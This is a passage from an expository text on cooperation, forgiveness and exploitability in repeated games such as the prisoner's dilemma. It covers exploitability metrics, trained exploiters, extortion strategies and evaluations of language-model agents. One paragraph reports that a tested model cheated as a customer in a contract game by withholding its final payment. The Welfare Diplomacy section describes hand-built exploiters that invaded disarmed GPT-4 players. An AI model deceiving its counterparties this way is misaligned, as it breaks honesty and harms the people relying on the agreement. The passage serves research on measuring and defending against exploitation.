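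| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC | Most an opponent can earn | What that leaves the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | −10 | −20 | 50 | 0 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | −1 | 16 | 32 | 27 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | −1 | 16 | 32 | 27 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 30 | −2 | 12 | 42 | 12 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 30 | −4 | 4 | 32 | 20.3 to 27 |
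| Win-stay lose-shift | 30 | −5 | 0 | 32 | 7 to 27 |

Always defect has the best Safety in the table and the worst SelfMatch, which is why Safety can't stand alone. IncentC separates strategies that SelfMatch treats as equal. Generous tit-for-tat still gives its partner a reason to cooperate, but a thin one, 4 points in ten rounds against tit-for-tat's 16. (How far g can rise before that reason disappears is a question in its own right.)

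SelfMatch is more informative when agents make mistakes. None do in the table, where six of the seven strategies have a SelfMatch of 30 and grim trigger has the same scores as tit-for-tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich also ran their test in Coins, a game on a five-by-five grid where a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. Their unconditionally cooperative agents had a SelfMatch of 68, a Safety of −58 and an IncentC of −41. The selfish agents scored 2, 0 and −58. A version of grim trigger scored almost the same as the selfish agents, with 2, 0 and −59. It treated every move that differed from its own standard for a cooperative move as a betrayal, so two copies of it soon stopped cooperating for good.

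### How a fixed defector misleads

Safety and IncentC compare only two partners, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Tit-for-two-tats does well on both measures. It loses only 2 points to the defector, and a partner earns 12 more points by cooperating with it than by defecting. Based on those columns alone, it would rank above generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift.

Yet the opportunist from the first section, which defects in every other round, averages 4 points per round against tit-for-two-tats, which averages 1.5. If the opportunist also defects in the tenth round, when it is too late for the agent to respond, it finishes with 42 points to the agent's 12. No opponent can score more than 32 against either of the strategies that tit-for-two-tats seemed to beat. The ranking reverses because a permanent defector triggers tit-for-two-tats's defence, whereas an intelligent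 exploiter stops just short of triggering it.

Adding the opponent's best response to the test fixes this case but not every case. Against win-stay lose-shift, an opponent that always defects earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, since the agent goes back to cooperating after each round in which both defected. Over ten rounds the opponent earns 30 points, the same as if it had always cooperated, so IncentC is 0. But the agent gets 30 if the opponent always cooperates and 5 if it always defects. The best response is ambiguous in the same way, because an opponent can reach the maximum of 32 by cooperating nine times and then defecting once, which leaves the agent 27, or by cooperating once and then defecting nine times, which leaves it 7. A purely selfish opponent has no reason to prefer either plan, so the agent can't safely count on getting 27, and a tester who reports only the opponent's gain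 will miss the difference.

Fixed exploiters remain common in tests of language models. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), models negotiate a supply contract and then carry it out over eleven weeks. One test opponent, the "Rational Exploiter", plays the best response to a party that always honours the contract, and doesn't adapt to the model under test. In these games, that means signing the contract and then never paying, as a customer, or never delivering, as a supplier. The models stood up to it fairly well, which shows that they notice a total default but not that they would notice a subtler one. When GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the tested models, cheated as a customer, it did so more subtly, typically paying until all the goods had arrived and then withholding the final payment.

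One improvement is to vary when defection happens. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of 20 test environments, includes an audit that tests defection throughout the game, defection only early or only late, a gradual withdrawal of cooperation over the last fifth of the game, and a single defection in the final step. The gradual withdrawal produced gains in 6 of the 20 environments, of at most 0.41 percent of the baseline return.

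In a second audit from the same package, one player halves its cooperation while the others hold theirs fixed, and the tester records whether that player gains at the others' expense. Every learning algorithm got identical results because the audit used scripted actions in place of the agents' own replies. The audit therefore measures how tempting exploitation is in each game, but not how well an agent defends against it, since that defence consists entirely of the agent's replies.

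### Training an exploiter

If a tester can't think of the right opponent, a learning program may find it. The tester freezes the agent and trains a second player against it, with the second player's own payoff as the reward. Because the agent no longer changes, it is just part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning applies (the program tries actions and repeats those that pay). The score is the same as the opponent's gain, with the trained exploiter in place of the perfect one:

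measured gain = what the trained exploiter earns against the agent − what mutual cooperation would pay it.

In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a strategy with no randomness, an opponent has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of moves, so a computer can try them all and find the exact best response. Two-player no-limit poker has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to search this way, so the practical substitute is to train an opponent to exploit the agent. The trained opponent's expected winnings are a lower bound on those of the true best response. A large gain therefore proves that the agent is exploitable, but a gain of zero may only mean that the training failed.

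Games small or simple enough to have a known answer show how loose the bound can be. Timbers and colleagues built an exploiter that combines reinforcement learning with a search through possible lines of play. They tested it in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, against a player that acts at random. When the exploiter stored its values in a table, it found over 99 percent of the available winnings, and when it used a neural network, it found 86 percent. In a much larger poker game, it found 69 percent of the winnings available against a player who always calls. An older method built on hand-written poker knowledge found 99 percent against that player, but only 65 percent against the random player, where the learned exploiter found nearly everything. Each method missed winnings that the other found, so a careful tester would use more than one.

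Even so, a trained exploiter gives much better evidence of an agent's exploitability than a match against a good player. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train an agent for Leduc poker, and it lost to a near-equilibrium strategy by 0.72 per game. An exact best response would have won about 2.4 per game, averaged over the two seats, which is slightly more than a best response would win against an agent that plays at random. The near-equilibrium strategy won less than a third as much as the best response because it wasn't designed to exploit its opponent.

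They also suggest recording how much training the exploiter needed. By the formula, a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, because a best response beats both every time. But the exploiter needs far more training to beat the strong program. For a cooperative agent, the amount of training seems at least as informative as the final score, because most of its opponents will not have played a million practice games against it.

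Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed retraining a selfish learner against a fixed agent as an extra measure of exploitability, and tried it in Coins. Paired with an unconditional cooperator, the learner learned to cheat. It also became greedy when paired with a selfish agent, but much more slowly, because the expert agent took the coins before the beginner could learn from them. So an exploiter can learn slowly because the agent is good at the game, even if the agent doesn't punish defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried retraining in a version of the video game Pong, but gave up because the learning algorithm was unstable. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) later trained exploiters against language models. They note that a worst-case guarantee is not straightforward to define outside zero-sum games.

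### Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) was an early attempt to score language models' exploitability in a game with more than two players. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over supply centres. In the original rules, only one power can win outright. In Welfare Diplomacy, each power earns points every year equal to its supply centres minus its military units, and aims to maximise its total over a fixed number of years. All the powers can do well if they all disarm, but a power that disarms is easy to invade.

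To measure exploitability, they replaced one or two of the seven players with exploiters and compared each exploiter's score with what the same country earned when the language model played all seven. Points are per year of play. The formula is

E = max over groups C of min over players i in C of [uᵢ(exploiters in C, the model elsewhere) − uᵢ(the model everywhere)].

The inner part is one exploiter's gain. For a group of two, the minimum is the smaller of the two gains, so the score is positive only if both exploiters gained. The maximum is then the highest score among a short list of groups. For single exploiters, the list had five countries, each of which starts with three supply centres. For pairs, it had five pairs of countries that don't share a border.

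The exploiter was built by hand from existing parts, after exploiters made by prompting a language model were much less effective. It starts by playing as the GPT-4 agent, negotiating and disarming like the other players. Once the other players have ten or fewer units left, or three years have passed, it switches to a policy that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning for the original, warlike game. When it holds more than ten supply centres, or two years remain, it switches back to the GPT-4 agent, disbands its army and collects points on the land it has taken.

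One exploiter was enough because the others had largely disarmed by the time it attacked and made little effort to coordinate a defence. The language models kept disbanding units next to openly aggressive neighbours, and still attributed peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it began invading. GPT-4 scored highest of any model when it played only with copies of itself. Its high self-play score coincided with high exploitability, as it does for the unconditional cooperator in the ten-round table.

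Adding a second exploiter lowered the score. Two exploiters conquered more of the map than one, but they had to share it, and the formula counts only the gain of the one that did worse. If a lone exploiter gained 10 points a year and a pair gained 7 and 5, the score would fall from 10 to 5 even though the victims lost more. Mukobi and colleagues add that they hadn't designed their exploiters to work together. Because the score measures whether every member of a group has an incentive to join in, rather than how much damage the group does, the drop doesn't show that the models coped better with two attackers.

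The scores are also rough. Each group of exploiters played only one game, so the researchers say their error bars understate the uncertainty. Taking the best of five single games tends to raise the estimate, since it favours whichever exploiter was lucky, while using a hand-built exploiter lowers it, since a better one might have taken more. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because the exploiter plays as GPT-4 for part of every game, whichever model it faces. Against a weaker model, some of its gain may come simply from playing Diplomacy better.

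## How forgiving can an agent be before exploiting it pays?

A player who means to cooperate can still defect, or seem to, when a message gets lost, a program has a bug, or a delivery arrives late. Game theorists call such accidents noise and distinguish two kinds. In an error of implementation, a player intends to cooperate but defects, and both sides see the defection. In an error of perception, a player cooperates but the other side sees a defection. An agent that punishes every accident will fall out with partners who meant well, but one that excuses them all will also excuse deliberate defections that look like accidents.

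### How one mistake spreads

Suppose two players both use tit-for-tat, and player A defects by accident in round 3 (C stands for cooperating, D for defecting).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| B's move | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| A's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

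In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 5 and in every round after that. Each now averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, call this a vendetta.

Only another error can end the cycle, and it may leave both players worse off. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both players return to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep copying each other's defections and earn 1 point a round. If accidental cooperation and accidental defection are equally likely, the pair spends a quarter of a long game in each of the four combinations of moves, so each player averages (R + S + T + P)/4 = 2.25.

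The error rate doesn't appear in that formula. Rarer errors make the good and bad spells longer but leave their shares the same, so one slip in a million moves eventually does as much damage as one in a hundred. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already found that tit-for-tat's performance drops drastically at arbitrarily low noise. (A short game offers some protection. If each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of any slip in ten rounds is only about 18 percent.)

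However, the average payoff depends heavily on how common accidental defections are relative to accidental cooperation. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a formula for two near-copies of tit-for-tat that allows the two rates to differ. If accidental defections are ten times as common, the average payoff falls to 1.26, not much better than permanent mutual defection. That may be the more realistic case, since lost messages and missed deadlines usually look like defections.

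### Two limits on generosity

Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by cooperating with probability g after a defection. Two copies still retaliate against each other after a slip, but only (1 − g)/g times on average before one forgives a defection. The average is nine retaliations at g = 0.1 and two at g = 1/3. The pair scores 5 points instead of 6 in each round of retaliation, so more generosity is always better between copies.

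Opponents who notice that some defections go unpunished limit how forgiving the agent can be. As with tit-for-tat, an opponent only needs to compare always cooperating, always defecting and alternating between the two. The agent deters exploitation if always cooperating gives the opponent at least as high a payoff as either of the other plans.

Take a single defection first. The opponent gains T − R = 2 in the round it defects. If it goes back to cooperating in the next round, the agent retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the opponent then gets S instead of R. Defecting once doesn't pay if

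T − R ≤ δ(1 − g)(R − S).

With g = 0 this is the condition for tit-for-tat, δ ≥ 2/3. Solving for g gives g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

An opponent who defects forever gets T in the first round. In every later round it gets T with probability g and P otherwise. Expressed as an average per round, with later rounds discounted, permanent defection doesn't pay if

(1 − δ)T + δ[gT + (1 − g)P] ≤ R,

which gives g ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

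As δ approaches 1, the limit approaches 1/3 for single defections and 1/2 for permanent defection. The limit for single defections is lower at every δ, so an agent that is slightly too generous is more vulnerable to an occasional defector than to a permanent one. At g = 0.4, for example, a permanent defector averages 2.6 points per round, less than it would get by cooperating, but an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3.1, which is more.

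Both limits fall in shorter games. At δ = 0.9, or ten rounds on average, they are 0.26 and 0.44, so an agent that forgives one defection in three is worth exploiting. Errors lower the limit itself much less. If 1 percent of both sides' moves go wrong, the limit of 1/3 drops to about 0.325.

The tighter limit can also be expressed as a minimum degree of reciprocity, which *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) defines as how strongly a strategy's cooperation depends on the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat has a degree of 1, generous tit-for-tat has a degree of 1 − g, and strategies that always cooperate or always defect have a degree of 0. At these payoffs, an agent needs a degree of at least 2/3 to deter a patient opponent.

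Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit Molander with the general formula for patient players, which sets g close to the smaller of (2R − S − T)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). These equal the two limits above when δ = 1. Molander compared strategies in pairs and concluded that an agent can add some unconditional generosity to tit-for-tat without risking exploitation.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached the same number by a different method in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, the experiment started with 99 randomly chosen strategies, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection. Nowak and Sigmund added a near-copy of tit-for-tat and let strategies spread according to their scores, using the same payoffs as here. At first the strategy closest to always defect seemed certain to take over. Then the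 near-copy of tit-for-tat began to displace it. Much later, a generous strategy replaced them both. Of all the strategies in the sample, it was the closest to always returning cooperation and forgiving a third of defections.

One computer run with one random sample is weak evidence for an exact figure, but Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved a simplified version of the result. Their population has three types: permanent defectors, players who use tit-for-tat with rare errors, and generous players. At these payoffs and for very small error rates, the generous players can drive out both other types if g is below about 1/3 and the starting mix favours them. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the defectors can still die out, but the tit-for-tat players survive alongside the generous players because they occasionally defect by accident, which raises their payoff against partners who forgive too readily.

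### What forgiveness buys and what it costs

The next table shows why an agent can hurt itself by being too generous, even below the limit. The second and third columns assume that each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, and the others ignore errors. The cooperation rate comes from Núñez Rodríguez and Neves's general formula, which for two copies reduces to q/(1 − p + q), where p is the probability of cooperating after a cooperation (0.99) and q is the probability of cooperating after a defection (0.01 + 0.98g).

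| g | Cooperation with a copy | Average payoff with a copy | Loss per round to a permanent defector | Defector's average | Most a patient opponent can average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 2.91 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 0.98 | 2.98 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.25 |

Forgiving one defection in ten repairs most of the damage. It raises the agent's payoff with a copy of itself by 0.66 points per round and lowers its payoff against a permanent defector by 0.1. Forgiving one in three adds only another 0.06 with a copy and more than triples the loss against a permanent defector. If the agent meets only copies of itself and permanent defectors, forgiving one in three does better than forgiving one in ten only when fewer than about 21 percent of its partners are defectors. The well-known value of 1/3 is the most an agent can forgive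 before exploiting it becomes profitable, and an agent that expects to meet many defectors should probably stay well below it.

At g = 1/3, a permanent defector averages 2.33 points when it could have had 3 by cooperating, which is enough to deter an opponent that cares about its own score. It doesn't deter an adversary, a faulty program that can only defect, or an opponent that has never tried cooperating and so hasn't seen how many points it earns. Against any of these, the agent loses an average of 4 points in ten rounds and 334 in a thousand, and the loss keeps growing for as long as they play.

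Lowering g slows the loss, but the loss still has no limit if g is fixed above zero. If g is zero, a single error starts a cycle of retaliation. An agent that looks only at the other side's last move therefore can't both limit its loss and return to cooperation after an error. An agent could instead track its losses and cap the total, or use more information to decide which defections to forgive.

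### Other ways to forgive

The table compares five rules after the same accident as before, player A's slip in round 3. In each case, both players use the same rule and make no further errors. The payoff changes are relative to uninterrupted cooperation.

| Rule | Moves in rounds 3 to 6 (A first) | Change for A, who slipped | Change for B | Loss to a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD | −1 every two rounds | −1 every two rounds | 1 in total |
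| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | Random, two retaliations on average | 0 | −3 | 0.33 per round |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC, CD, CC, CC | −1 | −1 | 1 in total |
| Tit-for-two-tats | DC, CC, CC, CC | +2 | −3 | 2 in total |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC, DD, CC, CC | 0 | −5 | 0.5 per round |

The third column also measures deterrence, because an opponent can fake an accidental slip. If the figure is positive, the opponent gains by faking one. If it is zero, a patient opponent is indifferent, and an impatient one will fake a slip.

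Contrite tit-for-tat looks best on these figures. Boerlijst and colleagues trace it to Robert Sugden's book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). The rule gives each player a good or bad standing. A player is provoked when it is in good standing and the other player isn't. Cooperating puts a player in good standing, and defecting without being provoked puts it in bad standing. The agent cooperates unless provoked. After A's slip, A is in bad standing and cooperates in round 4. B is provoked, so it defects in that round and keeps its good standing. A accepts the loss without retaliating, and both cooperate from round 5.

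A permanent defector never regains good standing, so the agent stops cooperating with it after one round and loses a single point, the same as plain tit-for-tat. The agent also recovers from accidents without letting a regular share of defections go unpunished. Boerlijst and colleagues ran simulations that started from populations of permanent defectors, with random new strategies and an error rate of 0.1 percent. Contrite tit-for-tat or its close relatives came to dominate 79 of 100 populations when T was 5.5, and 71 of 100 when T was 3.5. They report that this was also the main outcome when T was 5.

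But contrition requires both players to agree about who is in the wrong, which is a demanding condition. Suppose A wrongly believes that B has defected. A retaliates and considers itself justified. B saw no provocation, so it puts A in bad standing and retaliates, which A counts as a new offence. Each thinks it is only responding to the other, so they go back to taking turns defecting, for 2.5 points each.

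The partner also has to use the same convention. If a plain tit-for-tat player defects by mistake against a contrite one, the contrite player retaliates once, the other copies the retaliation, and the two keep retaliating in turn. Contrite tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift recover quickly when paired with a copy of themselves, but when they meet each other, the formula of Boerlijst and colleagues gives an average payoff of 2.33, barely above the 2.25 of two tit-for-tat players. Random generosity is cruder, but it needs no agreement about blame and works after both kinds of error.

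Tit-for-two-tats ignores the slip, so it restores cooperation faster than any other rule in the table, and it can also tolerate a single misread move. But it forgives every first defection, which amounts to g = 1, above the limit of 1/3, so an opponent who defects every other round collects the +2 each time. Randomness protects generous tit-for-tat from this, because an opponent can know that the agent forgives a third of defections without knowing whether it will forgive the next one.

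After a slip, two win-stay lose-shift players both defect for one round and then cooperate again. They recover just as well from a misread move. But the player who slipped has collected 5 and 1, the same 6 points it would have earned from two rounds of cooperation, so only the partner loses points. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for the strategy's stability as T + δP < R + δR. At T = 5 this becomes 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ, which is false for any δ below 1, so any opponent who discounts the future even slightly gains by defecting.

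Boerlijst and colleagues also propose a variant called Prudent Pavlov, which has simpler conventions for standing, and report that it is stable against both kinds of error. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) compares 26 simple strategies under noise in a game where players move in turn, and finds that forgiveness helps keep cooperation stable even when exploiters are present. Always defect and grim trigger remain equilibria of that game, so forgiveness makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that players will reach it.

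### Axelrod's tournaments, then and now

Tit-for-tat's reputation rests on two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, with the payoffs used here. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount their history in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Each submitted program played every other one, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 submissions. It won again in the second against a field of 63 submissions, most of them written by people who knew the first result and could prepare for it. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives once the other side cooperates again, it doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and it is simple.

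Neither tournament included noise, so neither tested how tit-for-tat copes with accidents, as critics pointed out early on. The field was also largely cooperative. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament's surviving Fortran code, they measured an average cooperation rate of 75 percent, and the top programs cooperated with one another almost all the time.

Knight and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times, because many programs involve chance and Axelrod had used only five games per pair. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen, originally third, won 31 percent. The historical result holds up, but Borufsen's program might have won with different random numbers. When they added up to four newer strategies to the field, in every possible combination from a library of 209, tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of the time, depending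 on how many they added.

Knight and colleagues then added noise to the rerun, giving each move a 1 percent chance of flipping. The average cooperation rate in the original field fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The new winner cooperated in 61 percent of rounds, slightly less than average, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70 percent. This is limited evidence against generosity, because the ranking rewards programs for taking points from weak entries as well as for cooperating with good ones. The 63 programs also predate the work on generous tit-for-tat, so the rerun never tested it under these conditions. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair to the original entrants, many of whom would have added some way of correcting errors if the rules had mentioned noise.

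Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested the remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They found generous tit-for-tat highly effective when the other players hadn't adapted to noise, and favoured the contrite version when they had. That fits the analysis above, since contrition works best among players who share the convention. Generosity can also do well without noise. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a 2012 tournament to the original field, generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.33 came third with 2.819 points per round, and plain tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812. Such a small gap is weak evidence about which is better, but the result shows that a strategy could forgive a third of defections and still score well against those opponents.

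Knight and colleagues tested 5 percent noise only in a much larger field of 272 strategies, many of them trained by computer to win such tournaments. The best of the original programs came 16th in that field without noise, fifth with 1 percent noise and third with 5 percent. Knight and colleagues suspect that some of the 1980 entries were too complex for their own tournament, which had no noise, and that the extra complexity helped only with noise.

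Borufsen's program normally plays much like tit-for-tat, but it recognises alternating retaliation and runs of mutual defection and has a routine for getting out of each. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or mostly hostile. Unlike a strategy with a fixed g, it can forgive freely after an accident and still stop cooperating with an opponent who keeps defecting. An opponent who knows the test could still exploit the program by defecting only as often as the test allows.

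### How people handle noise

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that when noise distorted some outcomes, people cooperated less with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat, which never forgives a defection. The paper recommends generosity as the remedy.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with each other in a Harvard laboratory. After each round the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, and in the main conditions each move had a 1 in 8 chance of being switched to its opposite. Players learned when the computer had switched their own move but not when it had switched their partner's, so they couldn't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one. A player who cooperated lost some points and gave the partner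 1.5 to 4 times as many, depending on the condition.

This much noise sharply limits how forgiving an agent can be. Even under tit-for-tat, a defection raises the chance of a defection in reply by only 75 percentage points, because the computer sometimes switches one of the moves. Putting that into the condition for a single defection gives an upper limit on g of 0.62 when the benefit is 4 times the cost, 0.39 at 2.5 times and 0.24 at twice. At 1.5 times, not even tit-for-tat deters defection, because a defection gains 2 points and loses an expected 1.97 in the next round. Fudenberg and colleagues likewise report that always defecting is the only equilibrium at that ratio. Participants cooperated 32 percent of the time there, compared with 49 to 61 percent at the ratios where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

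In those more favourable conditions, people were slow to retaliate. They cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without noise. After cooperation had broken down, they resumed cooperating 18 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 28 percent without noise. The second difference is small and the ranges overlap, so noise more clearly made people wait longer before punishing.

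Few participants seem to have played tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, although the payoffs in one condition had been chosen to make win-stay lose-shift an equilibrium. The most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats, a variant of it that punishes twice after two defections, and forms of grim trigger that wait for two or three defections before defecting permanently. These lenient strategies also did well. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones wherever cooperation could be an equilibrium, even though many participants in every condition defected throughout.

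The participants seem to have been lenient mainly for strategic reasons rather than out of kindness. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded this from how the participants divided money between themselves and a stranger and answered questions about their attitudes. They also concluded that concern for others played little part in who cooperated when the payoffs strongly favoured cooperation.

Participants forgave a first defection 63 to 77 percent of the time, which is above every limit on g just calculated. They avoided being exploited partly because they didn't keep forgiving at that rate, and partly because they met each partner only once, anonymously, for about eight rounds, with noise hiding the pattern of play. A partner had little chance to discover that someone was playing tit-for-two-tats, let alone to start defecting every other round. An agent that plays many games under a rule its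 opponents can study would not have that protection.

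## Can a strategy cooperate fully and never be beaten?

Two copies of tit-for-tat stop cooperating after a single mistake. Generous tit-for-tat recovers from mistakes, but a permanent defector earns more than it does for as long as they play. A strategy without either fault would cooperate fully with a copy of itself, even when mistakes happen, and would never earn less than its co-player over the long run. Whether such a strategy exists depends on how many past rounds it remembers. A strategy that remembers only one round can control an opponent's payoff to a surprising degree, but it can't have both properties.

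### How one player can tie two payoffs together

A memory-one strategy bases each move only on the previous round. Apart from the first move, four probabilities describe it completely: the chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation, after cooperating with a defector, after defecting on a cooperator, and after mutual defection. In that order, tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), win-stay lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1), and generous tit-for-tat is (1, g, 1, g).

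Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player can choose these four numbers so that the two players' long-run average payoffs always lie on a fixed straight line. The other player's strategy only determines where on the line the payoffs fall. A longer memory doesn't help the other player, because against a memory-one player any strategy with a longer memory earns exactly what some memory-one strategy would. Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies because the proof works by making a certain determinant equal to zero.

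Extort-2, with the probabilities (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), shows how this works without determinants. In the table, Extort-2's move is listed first, and a player's gain is its payoff minus P, the 1 point each player gets for mutual defection.

| Last round | Chance that Extort-2 cooperates next | Change in its cooperation | Its gain minus twice the other's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 | −1/9 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
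| It cooperated, the other defected | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 8 = −9 |
| It defected, the other cooperated | 1/3 | +1/3 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is Extort-2's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game this column must average zero, because Extort-2's frequency of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column is 18 times the third in every row, so it must also average zero, however the other player plays. Extort-2's average gain is therefore exactly twice the other player's.

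The general extortionate form is

own payoff − P = χ(other's payoff − P), with χ above 1.

Press and Dyson call χ (chi) the extortion factor. At χ = 1 the demand is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it. Other zero-determinant strategies hold the other player's average at a chosen value between 1 and 3. For example, (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) gives any opponent an average of 2, whether it cooperates or defects. No player can fix its own average in this way. (The idea also carries over to games whose payoffs change over time, as McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) show in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*.)

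### Extortion and generosity

Against a player who always cooperates, Extort-2 cooperates in three quarters of the rounds and defects in the rest. It averages (3 × 3 + 5)/4 = 3.5 points, and the cooperator averages (3 × 3)/4 = 2.25. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.5 and 1.25, the 2-to-1 ratio that Extort-2 enforces. The cooperator stays well above its security value, but it is still exploited, because Extort-2 raises its own payoff from 3 to 3.5 by lowering the cooperator's from 3 to 2.25.

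The cooperator still has no better reply than to cooperate every time, because its payoff and the extortioner's rise and fall together, and both are highest when it does. As χ grows and the extortioner gets greedier, the extortioner's best possible average payoff approaches 4.33 and the cooperator's falls toward 1. In that limit, the cooperator has no reason to cooperate.

An extortioner is normally unbeatable, because if both players gain, it gains more. This guarantee requires T + S ≥ 2P, the condition that also limited tit-for-tat's losses. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, consider payoffs that violate it, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3. By their formula, win-stay lose-shift averages −0.23 against an extortioner with χ = 2, and the extortioner averages −0.45. The extortioner's payoff is still twice the other player's, but both payoffs are losses, so the extortioner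 does worse.

The generous form of the rule uses the reward for mutual cooperation as its baseline:

R − own payoff = χ(R − other's payoff), with χ above 1.

Under this kind of strategy, the agent loses more than its opponent whenever payoffs fall short of full cooperation. At χ = 2, one example is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), which resembles generous tit-for-tat but forgives more readily after mutual defection than after being exploited. Against a permanent defector, the agent averages 0.78 and the defector 1.89. The defector is ahead and the agent is below its security value, but the defector would have earned 3 by cooperating. Two copies of this strategy earn 3 each.

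Two extortioners playing each other earn only 1 each. Extort-2 never cooperates after mutual defection, so once both have defected, neither cooperates again. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) shows that in a game that may stop after any round, an extortioner can't be the first to cooperate, so two of them defect from the start.

### Should an agent give in?

The table gives long-run averages against Extort-2, without errors.

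| Agent's strategy | Agent's average | Extort-2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 1.85 | 2.71 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1.63 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 0.1) | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat keeps both payoffs equal, and the only equal payoffs possible against Extort-2 are 1 point a round each. By refusing extortion this way, the agent earns 1.25 points a round less than it would by giving in, and the extortioner earns 2.5 less.

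Press and Dyson argue that the right response to an extortioner depends on whether it can still change its strategy. If it has fixed its strategy and no longer reacts, resistance only lowers the agent's own payoff. They simulated an agent that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its payoff against a fixed extortioner with χ = 5. In all ten runs shown, the agent ended up cooperating fully, with about 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. If the extortioner is watching for a reaction, the situation becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

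Suppose an agent refuses to yield for n rounds, after which the extortioner settles for mutual cooperation. Compared with yielding, the agent loses 1.25n points during the resistance and then gains 0.75 points a round. Refusal leaves the agent better off if the rest of the game lasts more than about 1.7 times as long as the resistance did. If the extortioner gives way only half the time, the rest of the game must last twice that long.

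An agent can resist extortion without refusing outright. Generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3 earns only 0.4 points a round less than yielding would, and it holds the extortioner to 2.71. The extortioner could have had 3 by cooperating, so if it compares the two figures, it has a reason to stop. The agent doesn't need to recognize that it is being extorted.

### Extortion against people

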